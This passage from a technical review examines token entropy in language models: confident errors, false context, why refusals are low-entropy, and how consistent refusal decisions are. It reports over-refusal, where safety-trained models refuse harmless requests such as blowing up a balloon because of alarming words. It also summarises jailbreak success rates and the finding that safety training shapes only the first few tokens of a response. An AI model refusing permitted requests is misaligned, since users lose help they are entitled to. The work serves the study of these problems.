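For those errors, the researchers compared Qwen3.5-9B's distributions with ones that led to correct answers and also put at least 0.2 probability on the right answer. The most likely form of the right answer had an average probability of 0.26 before an error and 0.78 before a correct answer. They conclude that the two cases differ in how far probability concentrates on one form. But part of the gap follows from the definitions. When greedy decoding picks a wrong token, every form of the right answer must be less likely than that token, so none can have a probability above 0.5, a limit that doesn't apply when the model answers correctly.

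In instruction-tuned models, the average probability of the wrong token rose with size, from about 0.3 in the smallest to 0.49 and 0.57 in the largest. In base models of the same sizes, it stayed near 0.3. Instruction tuning therefore seems to make larger models put more probability on their answers, whether right or wrong, which fits the loss of calibration described earlier. The largest Qwen model belongs to an older generation than the others, so comparing it with them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

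None of these first-token errors has very low entropy, because entropy can't be below 0.50 nats when at least 0.2 of the probability is on the right answer and the model picks something else. Checking the full distribution would have flagged many of them. Errors like "Adam Levine" are harder to catch at the first token, since entropy there can be near zero while the choice of person is still open. In models of 70 billion parameters or more, entropy at the second token was also only 0.05 to 0.10 nats when that token still fitted the right answer. The researchers interpret this as commitment to a wrong phrase. But in their example, where the model answers "George Washington Carver" instead of "George Washington", the second token is "Washington", which is in both names, so its low entropy doesn't show that the model was certain of the wrong man.

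First-token entropy also can't show which attempt failed when a model answers the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time, because both attempts start from the same distribution. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) studied such pairs and found that they diverged at the first generated token. It then copied activations from one attempt into the other. Activations from a wrong attempt made a correct one wrong in 87.5 percent of cases, while activations from a correct attempt corrected a wrong one in only 33.3 percent, compared with 10 to 13 percent for control interventions. Intervening over several tokens corrected wrong attempts more often. A wrong start may therefore be hard to reverse even in a model that can produce the right answer.

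### Misleading context

False information in the prompt can also produce confident errors. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) tested Fanar1-9B, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, and 1,000 from Natural Questions. The models answered with no passage, with an accurate passage that supported the right answer, and with a version of that passage that GPT-4.1-mini had rewritten to contain plausible falsehoods. The researchers sampled 15 answers to each question in each condition. They counted a question as mostly correct if more than 60 percent of the answers were right and as mostly wrong if fewer than 40 percent were.

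Most questions got almost no correct answers when the models were given false passages. The important cases are questions that a model got mostly right without a passage and mostly wrong with a false one. On these questions, uncertainty stayed low or fell in all three models, most clearly in Gemma. A rise might have been expected, since the models could evidently answer the questions unaided.

The researchers did not measure entropy in this comparison. They used the $K$ largest logits at each token, $a_1, \ldots, a_K$, to compute

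$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k + 1)}$$

which is low when the logits are large. Adding the same number to every logit lowers this score but leaves the probabilities, and so the entropy, unchanged. They also averaged only the lowest scores in each response, which describes its most confident tokens and could miss a single uncertain choice.

Their opening example does allow a rough comparison with entropy. They asked Qwen2.5-7B who the US president was and listed five of its next-token logits in each condition. At temperature 1, the entropy over those five tokens alone was 0.09 nats with no context, when the model answered "Joe Biden". It was practically zero after the false statement that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, which the model repeated. When the prompt merely told the model to think about who had won, entropy was 0.49 nats and the answer was cautious.

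Accurate passages reduced uncertainty too. Low uncertainty in these experiments probably means that the passage determined what the model wrote, whether or not the passage was true. A later section discusses conflict between a prompt and what a model has learned.

Zhou and colleagues also compared ways of detecting wrong answers without an added passage. The mean log probability of the response did well on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.81 across the three models. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it fell to between 0.55 and 0.60, close to guessing. Probes that read activations averaged over selected tokens scored 0.77 to 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.73 to 0.76 on TruthfulQA. The probes had the advantage of training on labelled answers, but they scored about the same as log probability on TriviaQA and did much better only on TruthfulQA, where a model is most likely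 to have learned the wrong answer.

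## Why refusals are written with low entropy

Refusals usually have low entropy. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, measured this in four instruction-tuned models. They made 1,000 jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and compared the mean response entropy of refusals with that of harmful answers.

| Model | Refusals | Harmful answers | Sorted correctly by the best threshold |
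|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 74% |

The last column gives the share of responses that the best entropy threshold would sort correctly if refusals and harmful answers were equally common. It is derived from a statistic in the paper, the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions. Guessing would sort 50 percent correctly, so the two groups overlap a good deal despite the clear difference in averages. A threshold chosen for one model also wouldn't suit another, because refusals by Qwen2.5-3B had almost as much entropy as harmful answers by Qwen2.5-7B.

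Shen and colleagues also compared refusals and harmful answers position by position, which reduces the effect of length. Entropy was low from the start of a refusal and stayed low, while in harmful answers it was higher and more variable throughout, so length alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

They also grouped tokens by function. Words of refusal and warning, such as "I cannot" and "illegal", had the lowest entropy, and words they associated with compliance had the highest. The compliance list mixes stock openings such as "Sure" with ordinary verbs such as "create" and "build". It also includes "help", "assist" and "provide", which are common in refusals. This comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether the models were hesitant to comply.

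### Rewarding low entropy

Shen and colleagues turned the gap into a training method. For each of about 15,000 prompts from a safety dataset, the model wrote four responses at temperature 1. The reward $r_i$ for each response was its mean entropy with the sign reversed, and the training algorithm compared it with the rewards for the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

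Training made responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely, while a penalty kept the model close to its original probabilities. No person or program judged whether a response was safe. If two refusals have mean entropies of 0.4 and 0.5, and two harmful answers have 1.1 and 1.2, the refusals get $A_i$ values of about 1.1 and 0.8, and the harmful answers get −0.8 and −1.1. If all four responses are harmful, the method still reinforces those with the lowest entropy.

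The tests used 100 harmful requests, each combined with 20 kinds of jailbreak. The four models resisted between 83 and 96 percent of these attempts before training and between 98.7 and 100 percent afterwards. Their scores in mathematics and programming mostly stayed the same or rose slightly.

In further tests on two of the models, the direction of the reward mattered. Rewarding high entropy reduced resistance from 84 to 72 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 85 to 76 percent in Qwen2.5-3B, while random rewards made almost no difference. Rewarding low perplexity worked almost as well as rewarding low entropy.

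Low entropy was a useful training signal on these prompts, but it could be useful without reflecting any belief the model has about harm. The method will produce more refusals whenever refusals are the most predictable of the sampled responses, whatever the reason. The paper prints six refusals that Llama-3.2-3B wrote after training. All six begin with "I can't" or "I cannot", and five end with the same question offering other help.

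The researchers stopped training after 30 steps because longer training made the models worse at mathematics and occasionally led them to refuse harmless questions. Such refusals are an expected result of rewarding predictable wording, because a stock refusal is predictable whatever the question. None of the benchmarks measured false refusals directly, so it is hard to tell how many the first 30 steps caused.

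### From low entropy to "knowing" when to refuse

The abstract of *Safety Instincts*, as presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, still concludes that models intrinsically "know" when to refuse. Getting from the measurements to this conclusion takes three claims:

1. Refusals have lower entropy than harmful answers.
2. The difference does not come from the way refusals are worded.
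3. The difference therefore reflects a belief that the model should refuse.

The experiment supports the claim about entropy. The paper offers no test of the claim about wording, and its own explanation of the gap points the other way. Shen and colleagues propose that safety training teaches a model a set $\mathcal{R}$ of refusal templates, so that the probability of a response $o$ to a harmful request $q$ is roughly

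$$P(o \mid q) \approx \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \alpha_r \, P(o \mid r)$$

where $\alpha_r$ is the probability of using template $r$. Each template allows little variation, so the mixture has low entropy. If a model chose evenly among ten completely fixed templates of 30 tokens each, the choice would contribute $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, to the whole response. That is only 0.08 nats per token. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals averaged 0.477, so they must have varied more than this, perhaps because many of them mention the particular request. But the explanation is about wording. A model that had learned the templates would produce low-entropy refusals whether or not it also represented the request as harmful.

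Shen and colleagues note that this mixture has much lower entropy than a uniform distribution over responses, but so does any fluent text. A comparison with harmless answers of similar length would be more useful, but they do not report one. If the high entropy of harmful answers came from a conflict with safety training, harmless answers should have lower entropy because they involve no such conflict. Harmless and harmful answers should have about the same entropy if the gap between refusals and harmful answers came from comparing stock phrases with freely written text.

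How researchers identify refusals could also widen the gap. One of the detectors Shen and colleagues used in their safety tests searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". If they sorted the 1,000 responses this way, they would have counted refusals without such phrases as harmful answers, leaving mostly formulaic text in the refusal group.

### Refusing without the stock sentence

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, varied the wording of refusals in training data. They used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which had no earlier instruction tuning to complicate the comparison, and trained each on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. In one version of the data, the safety responses opened with a stock refusal and then explained it. In another, they gave only the explanation. When a prompt asks about the consequences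 of putting a fork in the microwave, the first version of the response begins "I apologize, I must decline", and the second begins "It is not safe".

Both versions of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2 percent of the requests in AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. The other three models complied with between 0 and 4 percent after either kind of training. The table gives mean first-token entropy on 250 AdvBench requests and 250 ordinary requests from AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

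| Model | Harmful, with stock sentence | Harmful, without | Ordinary, with stock sentence | Ordinary, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

A model has an entropy of 0.04 nats if it gives one opening a probability of about 0.993 and a single alternative the rest. An entropy of 1.11 nats is about that of three equally likely openings. Removing one sentence from Llama's training responses produced this difference without changing its compliance with AdvBench prompts.

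The ordinary requests provide part of the control missing from *Safety Instincts*. With the stock sentence, first-token entropy was much lower on harmful requests than on ordinary ones. Without it, entropy was higher on harmful requests in all four models. Low first-token entropy therefore depends on whether the model has learned a standard way to begin a refusal, and is not a general property of refusing.

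This is strong evidence that wording matters, but it has limits. Kim and Kim measured entropy only at the first token, while the gap that Shen and colleagues found continued through the response, so part of that gap could have another cause. Kim and Kim also used greedy decoding, which produces one response per prompt. The models trained without the stock sentence might comply more often under random sampling, and some of their extra entropy would then come from variation in whether they refuse.

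### The effect on false refusals

The stock sentence also made the models refuse harmless requests more often. Kim and Kim tested this with XSTest-Safe and OKTest, two sets of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" They trained further versions of each model to find out which feature of the sentence was responsible. The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama-3.1-8B complied with. Ideally, this is low on the harmful sets, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and high on the harmless ones.

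| Safety responses used in training | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest-Safe | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 2 | 4 | 44 | 46 |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then explanation | 2 | 2 | 55 | 55 |
| Explanation, then stock refusal | 2 | 4 | 60 | 54 |
| Explanation only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |

Another language model judged compliance, counting partial or evasive answers to harmless questions as failures. Its ratings agreed well with human ratings on these questions. Removing the stock sentence greatly increased compliance on the harmless sets, but also slightly increased it on MaliciousInstruct.

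"Thank you for asking!" has nothing to do with safety, but training Llama with this opening reduced its compliance with harmless prompts almost as much as training it with the refusal did. The phrase appeared before every safety explanation in training and nowhere else, so the model could learn to produce it in response to alarming words and then continue with a warning. The effect was weaker in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 73 percent of OKTest prompts after training with this opening, 55 percent with the stock refusal and 76 percent with the explanation alone. Kim and Kim do not report entropy for the thank-you version, but I expect it to be low at the first token because the opening is as fixed as the refusal.

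Response length doesn't explain the difference in false refusals. When Kim and Kim cut each explanation to its first sentence, the training responses averaged 98 characters, close to the average of 89 for stock refusals alone. Llama trained on these short explanations complied with 74 percent of XSTest-Safe prompts, compared with 48 percent after training on stock refusals alone. The effect also appeared in larger models. Leaving out the stock sentence raised compliance from 50 to 75 percent in Llama-3.1-70B and from 42 to 79 percent in Qwen2.5-72B.

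Entropy was low even when the refusals were mistaken. With the stock sentence, Llama-3.1-8B failed to comply with 61 percent of XSTest-Safe prompts, but its mean first-token entropy on those prompts was 0.25 nats, well below the 0.62 on ordinary requests. Many of the false refusals must therefore have begun with little uncertainty about the first token. Someone who took low entropy as a sign that a refusal was correct would have accepted them.

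Kim and Kim then blanked out one word of the prompt at a time, measured how first-token entropy changed, and inspected the results for 79 XSTest-Safe questions. In the model trained with the stock sentence, the influential words were superficially risky in 48 cases and uninformative in 24. In the model trained on explanations alone, they were relevant to the meaning of the question in 78 cases. Entropy is useful here because Kim and Kim compared it before and after a controlled change to the prompt.

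A further experiment attached the refusal sentence only to training examples containing a particular word. When the word was "shoot", Llama's compliance with harmless questions about shooting, such as where to shoot a good photo, fell from 88 to 72 percent, while its compliance with questions containing "drug" stayed at 80 percent. The effect wasn't completely specific to "shoot", because compliance with questions about money also fell, from 60 to 42 percent.

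False refusals remain a common side effect of safety training, according to *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026). Repetitive training data probably contributes to them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues report in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* that safety datasets have a token entropy of about 9.18, compared with 12.05 for general instruction data. These figures describe the variety of tokens in the data, not a model's uncertainty at any position. But a model trained on repetitive text will tend to give the standard phrases in that text high probability.

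### Safety training and the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training acts mainly on the opening of a response. When they gave two models 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time, and an instruction-tuned Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" 96.7 percent of the time.

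They then compared each safety-trained model with its base model on harmful answers that another model had written. At every position, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two next-token distributions:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is a token's probability in the safety-trained model and $q_i$ is its probability in the base model. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it can detect changes that leave entropy the same. Suppose a base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.95 and "I" a probability of 0.05, and safety training swaps the two probabilities. Entropy is 0.20 nats before and after, but the divergence is 2.65 nats.

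The safety-trained model's next-token predictions differed from the base model's much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on, when their predictions were similar. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

Opening with a refusal can prevent most harmful responses, even in a model without safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 68.6 percent of the instructions, but to only 2.1 percent when the researchers supplied "I apologize, but I cannot" as the first words. For the base version of Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. In ordinary writing, people who begin by declining usually go on declining, and base models learn this pattern from text. Safety training can therefore prevent many harmful responses simply by making such openings likely.

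Qi and colleagues suggest why safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response. People who write example responses rarely begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses from the first word almost never starts a harmful answer, so training doesn't penalize it for continuing one. When the researchers added examples that begin with a harmful answer and then refuse, the effects of training extended further into the response.

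These results suggest another explanation for the high entropy of harmful answers in *Safety Instincts*. If safety training barely changes the later positions, the high entropy there may be normal for detailed instructions or stories and not a sign of continuing conflict. The evidence is indirect, because Shen and colleagues studied newer models and included the models' own harmful answers. Measuring the entropy of the base versions on the same answers would help settle the question.

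Standard openings are also common in newer Llama models. Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025) averaged the first-token probabilities of Llama-3-8B-Instruct over many requests in their paper on *SDialog*, a toolkit for studying conversational systems. "I" had an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests. On harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", at 0.26.

The 0.95 average means that the model gave "I" a probability below 0.5 on at most a tenth of the harmful requests. The harmless figure is harder to interpret. If the model were certain to begin with "Here" on a quarter of harmless requests and certain of some other word on each of the rest, "Here" would average about 0.25 even though first-token entropy was zero on every request. The averages show that responses share an opening on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. They don't show how uncertain the model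 is on any one harmless request.

In a related model, Llama-3.1-8B, the shared opening identifies refusals well. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examined the model's answers to open-ended questions on hazardous topics and found that "I" opened the large majority of refusals and almost no compliant answers, which most often began with "The" or "To". The probability of "I" is therefore a reasonable estimate of how likely this model is to refuse such a question. First-token entropy is a worse estimate, because it would be just as low if the model were almost certain to begin with "The".

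### Other stock replies

Like refusals, replies to thanks and greetings can be formulaic. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) tried to recognise all three kinds of reply from the first token so that a system could avoid generating the rest. They assembled about 3,000 conversations in four groups: harmful requests, thanks, greetings and ordinary chat. For each conversation, they recorded the log probabilities of the possible first tokens of the reply. A simple classifier then assigned each conversation to the group most common among the three conversations with the most similar probabilities.

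The classifier was right at least 99.4 percent of the time for three open models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. It was right 97.4 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 97.9 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though their interfaces returned only the 20 most likely tokens. These figures may be somewhat optimistic because many conversations reused the same prompts or thank-you messages, so the examples the classifier used for comparison could include some very similar to a test case.

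Kainan and Zychlinski used the probabilities of particular tokens, which can't be recovered from entropy. Entropy could be equally low at the start of "I cannot" and "You're welcome!", so low entropy alone is not evidence of a belief about safety.

Refusals with quite different causes also had similar first-token probabilities. The researchers had taken some ordinary prompts from a dataset without the accompanying text, so requests such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" had no sentence to translate. The probabilities for these prompts were close to those for harmful requests, because the models had to explain that they couldn't help. The same happened when the researchers asked for a Black Forest cake recipe after a system prompt had forbidden the assistant to provide one. Without that instruction, the probabilities for the recipe request were less similar to those for refusals.

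## Uncertainty about whether to refuse

A model can be uncertain about how to word a refusal or about whether to refuse, and first-token entropy combines the two. Suppose a model refuses prompt A half the time, always starting with "I", and otherwise answers, starting with one of four other equally likely tokens. It always answers prompt B, starting with one of the same four tokens, again equally likely. First-token entropy is 2 bits for both prompts, although the model is uncertain about whether to refuse only for prompt A.

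| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "I" | 0.5 | 0 |
| Probability of each other opening | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| First-token entropy (nats) | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Decision entropy (nats) | 0.69 | 0 |
| Wording entropy given the decision (nats) | 0.69 | 1.39 |

The first token reveals the decision for both prompts, so the entropy divides in the same way as it did between meaning and wording:

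$$H(\text{token}) = H(\text{decision}) + H(\text{token} \mid \text{decision})$$

For prompt A, wording entropy is zero when the model refuses and 1.39 nats when it answers, which averages 0.69.

If refusals and answers can begin with the same token, some uncertainty about the decision remains after that token, and the formula needs another term:

$$H(\text{token}) = H(\text{decision}) + H(\text{token} \mid \text{decision}) - H(\text{decision} \mid \text{token})$$

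If one of the four openings for answers to prompt A is also "I", as in "I'd be happy to help", first-token entropy falls from 1.39 to 1.07 nats, although the model is still equally likely to refuse or answer.

### Estimating the decision separately

The probability that Llama-3.1-8B begins its answer with "I" is a reasonable estimate of how likely it is to refuse a question on a hazardous topic. Qwen3-8B also begins some refusals with "As a language model", so *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* counts both "I" and "As" for that model. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) instead adds up the probabilities of complete refusal phrases from a fixed list. This avoids relying on one token but misses refusals worded differently.

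*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out a related weakness of refusal rates. A rate can rise because the model has become more likely to refuse in general, or because it has become more likely to produce one particular sentence. On 250 harmless prompts, one Qwen-based model worded every outright refusal as "Sorry, I can't do that." To separate the two explanations, the researchers computed each model's probabilities for the same set of harmful answers and refusals, including generic refusals they had not used as training targets.

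A model's activations can reveal whether it is likely to refuse before it writes anything. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on activations at the last token of the prompt. In seven open models of up to 27 billion parameters, it predicted whether greedy decoding would produce a refusal, with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996. Many of the prompts were probably clear-cut, which would make refusals easier to predict.

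The classifier can't predict which of several samples for a prompt will be a refusal, because they all start from the same activations. At temperature 2, between 14.5 and 38.2 percent of the prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. Howard and colleagues also found that 43 percent of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's samples at temperature 2 departed from its greedy refusals within four tokens, but about half of these only switched to another way of refusing.

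### How often the decision changes

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds (numbers that fix the sampler's random draws) at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The last three columns below show the percentage of prompts whose label changed at least once.

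| Model | Responses that were refusals | Any of 20 samples | Five at temperature 0 | Five at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 78.5% | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.5% | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Qwen3-8B refused most often but also changed its label on the most prompts, so a high refusal rate doesn't mean a model refuses consistently.

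A prompt counts as changing if even one of its responses gets a different label. If each response has a 5 percent chance of getting the less common of two labels, the label will change in 64 percent of sets of 20 samples but only 23 percent of sets of five. Decision entropy is just 0.20 nats here. Larsen's stability index, the share of a prompt's responses that have its most common label, is more informative. It was below 0.8 for 7 to 12 percent of prompts, depending on the model.

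On average, the label changed for 24.9 percent of prompts, but only 17.8 percent switched between refusal and some degree of compliance. The other 7.1 percent varied only between partial and full compliance. One prompt received 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. Its entropy over all three labels is 1.01 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10, but the entropy over whether the model refused is only 0.42 nats. These figures combine four temperatures, so they don't describe the model's uncertainty at any one temperature.

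Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable, with a mean index of 0.568 over 112 prompts. Self-harm requests were the most stable, at 0.990, but there were only 15. Larsen suggests that models are unsure whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. Responses that summarise a song or quote a few lines of it may also be hard to label. The model refused one request for copyrighted content 2 times, answered it partially 11 times and answered it fully 7 times.

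The category figures need some caution. Larsen assigned categories by searching for keywords, and the figures imply about 132 prompts with an index below 0.8 in just three categories (copyright, hacking and misinformation). That is more than the total reported for any model, which may be because some prompts were in more than one category.

### Judge error and temperature zero

The judge's mistakes can look like changes in the model's decision. If a model refuses each prompt all 20 times and the judge mislabels 1 percent of responses at random, about 18 percent of prompts will have at least one response labeled as something other than a refusal.

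Larsen checked the labels for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with a second judge, Llama-3.1-70B. The two judges agreed on 89.1 percent of responses, but most of these were refusals. Of the 2,915 responses that Haiku labelled as full compliance, Llama-3.1-70B gave 1,417 the same label and labelled 940 as refusals. Counting only the responses on which the judges agreed lowered the share of prompts with a changed label from 26.8 to 17.5 percent. The lower figure may be an underestimate, because the discarded responses probably include many borderline ones.

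Judge disagreement can have a much larger effect. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models again about harmless prompts they had refused. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated share of prompts on which the decision could change ranged from 1.1 to 29.1 percent, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements between two judges.

Labels also changed at temperature zero, where greedy decoding should in principle give the same response every time. The makeup of a batch of prompts can affect the order in which a computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds the results. When two tokens have almost equal logits, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response may then differ. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that only 12 to 58 percent of greedy responses were identical across runs,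 while 1.0 to 4.3 percent of the refusal verdicts changed.

Larsen also found that wording changed more often than the decision. Across five greedy responses per prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's text differed on 82.4 percent of prompts, but its label changed on only 9.2 percent. Some label changes were errors by the judge, Haiku, which gave inconsistent labels to five identical responses for 9 of 154 Qwen prompts and 1 of 643 Llama prompts. Larsen had left Haiku at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed.

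### What it means to "waver"

Larsen writes that models "waver" more on borderline requests, because prompts with higher compliance rates had lower stability (the correlation was between −0.47 and −0.70 within each model). Much of this correlation follows from how the stability index works. If a model fully complies with a prompt 4 times in 20 and refuses the rest of the time, its index can't be above 0.8. Since the models refused most prompts most of the time, almost any compliance lowered the index.

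The word "waver" may suggest that a model goes back and forth before deciding, but repeated sampling can't show this. A model could assign equal probabilities to refusing and answering every time, and the results would differ only because of random sampling. Larsen did not measure token entropy, so it is unclear whether entropy would have identified the unstable prompts.

A model could also start to comply and then refuse within the same response. Howard and colleagues found that such responses made up only 4.3 percent of the refusals under greedy decoding that their method failed to recognise from the opening words.

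In reasoning models, the decision whether to refuse can depend on the chain of thought. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined prompts for which different chains led to different outcomes, but the outcome hardly varied once a given chain was complete. Decision entropy for such a prompt is high before the reasoning starts and close to zero when the final answer begins. Measuring entropy only at the first token of the final answer would therefore miss the earlier uncertainty. The researchers selected prompts with this pattern, so their results don't show how common it is.

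### Similar prompts, different decisions

A model may always refuse one version of a request and always answer another. Decision entropy is then zero for each prompt, even though the model treats the two inconsistently. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on choices between a gamble and a certain outcome. On one task, the system refused 89 percent of calls when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the certain outcome came first. A safety filter returned these refusals without giving a reason. If the filter works separately from the model, the model's token entropy may not reflect the filter's decisions.

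*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) uses the term "semantic confusion" for inconsistent decisions about whether to refuse prompts with the same intent. The researchers took 2,000 prompts from tests of false refusals and generated five paraphrases of each. Every model responded to each prompt once at temperature zero, and the researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "sorry" and "can't".

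For each refused prompt $r$, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. They then compared $r$ with each accepted prompt $a$ using the score

$$0.4\,\text{drift}(a,r) + 0.1\,\text{shift}(a,r) + 0.5\,\text{contrast}(a,r)$$

Drift measures differences between the vectors for the prompts' tokens, shift measures differences between the tokens' probabilities, and contrast is the rescaled difference in perplexity. A refused prompt's confusion index is the average over the five pairs. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75.

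Mistral 7B and Qwen3-8B refused almost the same share of prompts, 4.65 and 4.66 percent, but their confusion rates were 40.9 and 0.4 percent. This hundredfold difference comes largely from the threshold of 0.75, which is just above Mistral's average index of 0.737 but more than two standard deviations above Qwen's average of 0.670. Both models' standard deviations were below 0.04.

The token-level signals vary among prompt pairs whose overall meaning is about equally similar, so they contain information that sentence similarity misses. It is less clear that this information concerns refusal. The probabilities and perplexities are for the words of the prompts, so they measure how predictable the model finds the user's text rather than how uncertain it is about its own response. The score also rises as the two prompts become more different. If a model refused one prompt and accepted an almost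 identical one, the score would be close to zero, even though this would be the clearest kind of inconsistency.

Comparing pairs of one refused and one accepted prompt with equally similar pairs of accepted prompts would show whether the score is related to refusal. Anonto and colleagues don't report this comparison. Their filter also allowed fairly loose paraphrases, so the prompts in some pairs may have differed in intent.

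### Entropy over the words of a harmful prompt

Entropy can also be measured while a model reads a prompt. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) did this for harmful and harmless prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B, using the logit lens. The logit lens converts the vectors in earlier layers to logits with the step the model normally applies after its last layer. This gives a rough next-token distribution, and so an entropy, at each layer. The paper tested whether the average entropy over a prompt, or the entropy's tendency to rise or fall from one token to the next, could identify harmful prompts.

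About two-thirds of the way through the network, the entropy trend separated harmful from harmless prompts better than average entropy did in Llama and Gemma, with an AUROC of about 0.80 compared with 0.66. In Qwen3, average entropy did better, at 0.86 compared with 0.75. At the final layer, average entropy had an AUROC of 0.91 in Llama and 0.92 in Qwen3, well above the trend. The paper's conclusion that average entropy carries little information about harmful intent therefore applies mainly to the middle layers of Llama and Gemma.

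The direction of the trend also differed, with entropy tending to fall over harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen3 but rise in Gemma. When the researchers used harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about disposing of hazardous medical waste, the AUROC for the trend fell to between 0.32 and 0.42, meaning that the harmless prompts showed the supposedly harmful pattern more strongly than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the trend reflects how a prompt is written more than whether it is harmful. They did not record whether the models refused, so their results don't connect the trend to decision entropy.

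*TERM* (2026) found a similar problem with attention entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. In many layers across ten models, attention entropy separated harmful from harmless prompts less well when the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions instead of GSM8K problems.

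## What internal conflict means and how it has been measured

A language model has an internal conflict when its activations support incompatible responses at the same time. For example, some activations might make the model more likely to refuse a request while others make it more likely to answer. The conflict doesn't have to show in the output.

Uncertainty, difficulty and inconsistency can all occur without internal conflict. A model that has no information about the village church in the earlier example may spread its probability over many saints because it has little support for any of them. A model may fail at a hard proof because it has no workable approach, not because two approaches compete. It may also refuse one wording of a request and answer another, with each wording producing support for only one of the two responses.

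A request for a random digit shows how high entropy can be when nothing is in conflict. If the model gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, token entropy is $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. But every digit satisfies the request, so whatever supports 7 is no reason to avoid 3. (A broader definition from psychology, discussed below, could include this case.)

A model can also have internal conflict when its token entropy is low. Suppose its middle layers support "Yes" and "No" about equally, and a later layer suppresses "No", leaving final probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The entropy is 0.06 nats, the same as if "No" had never had much support.

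*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) measures a conflict that barely affects the output. The design comes from the Stroop task, in which people have to name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in green, while the habit of reading the word interferes. Wang's prompts give a familiar word a temporary meaning. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". Under that definition "forest" is the right answer, but the ordinary meaning favours "hospital". The control prompt replaces "doctor" with a neutral word such as "class" and keeps the same two candidate answers.

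With "class", the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B gave "forest" a log probability 16.8 nats higher than "hospital". With "doctor", the difference fell to 8.0 nats. The odds in favour of "forest" dropped from about 19 million to one to about 3,000 to one, but the model would still almost never answer "hospital". If these were the only two possible answers, the entropy with "doctor" would be just 0.003 nats.

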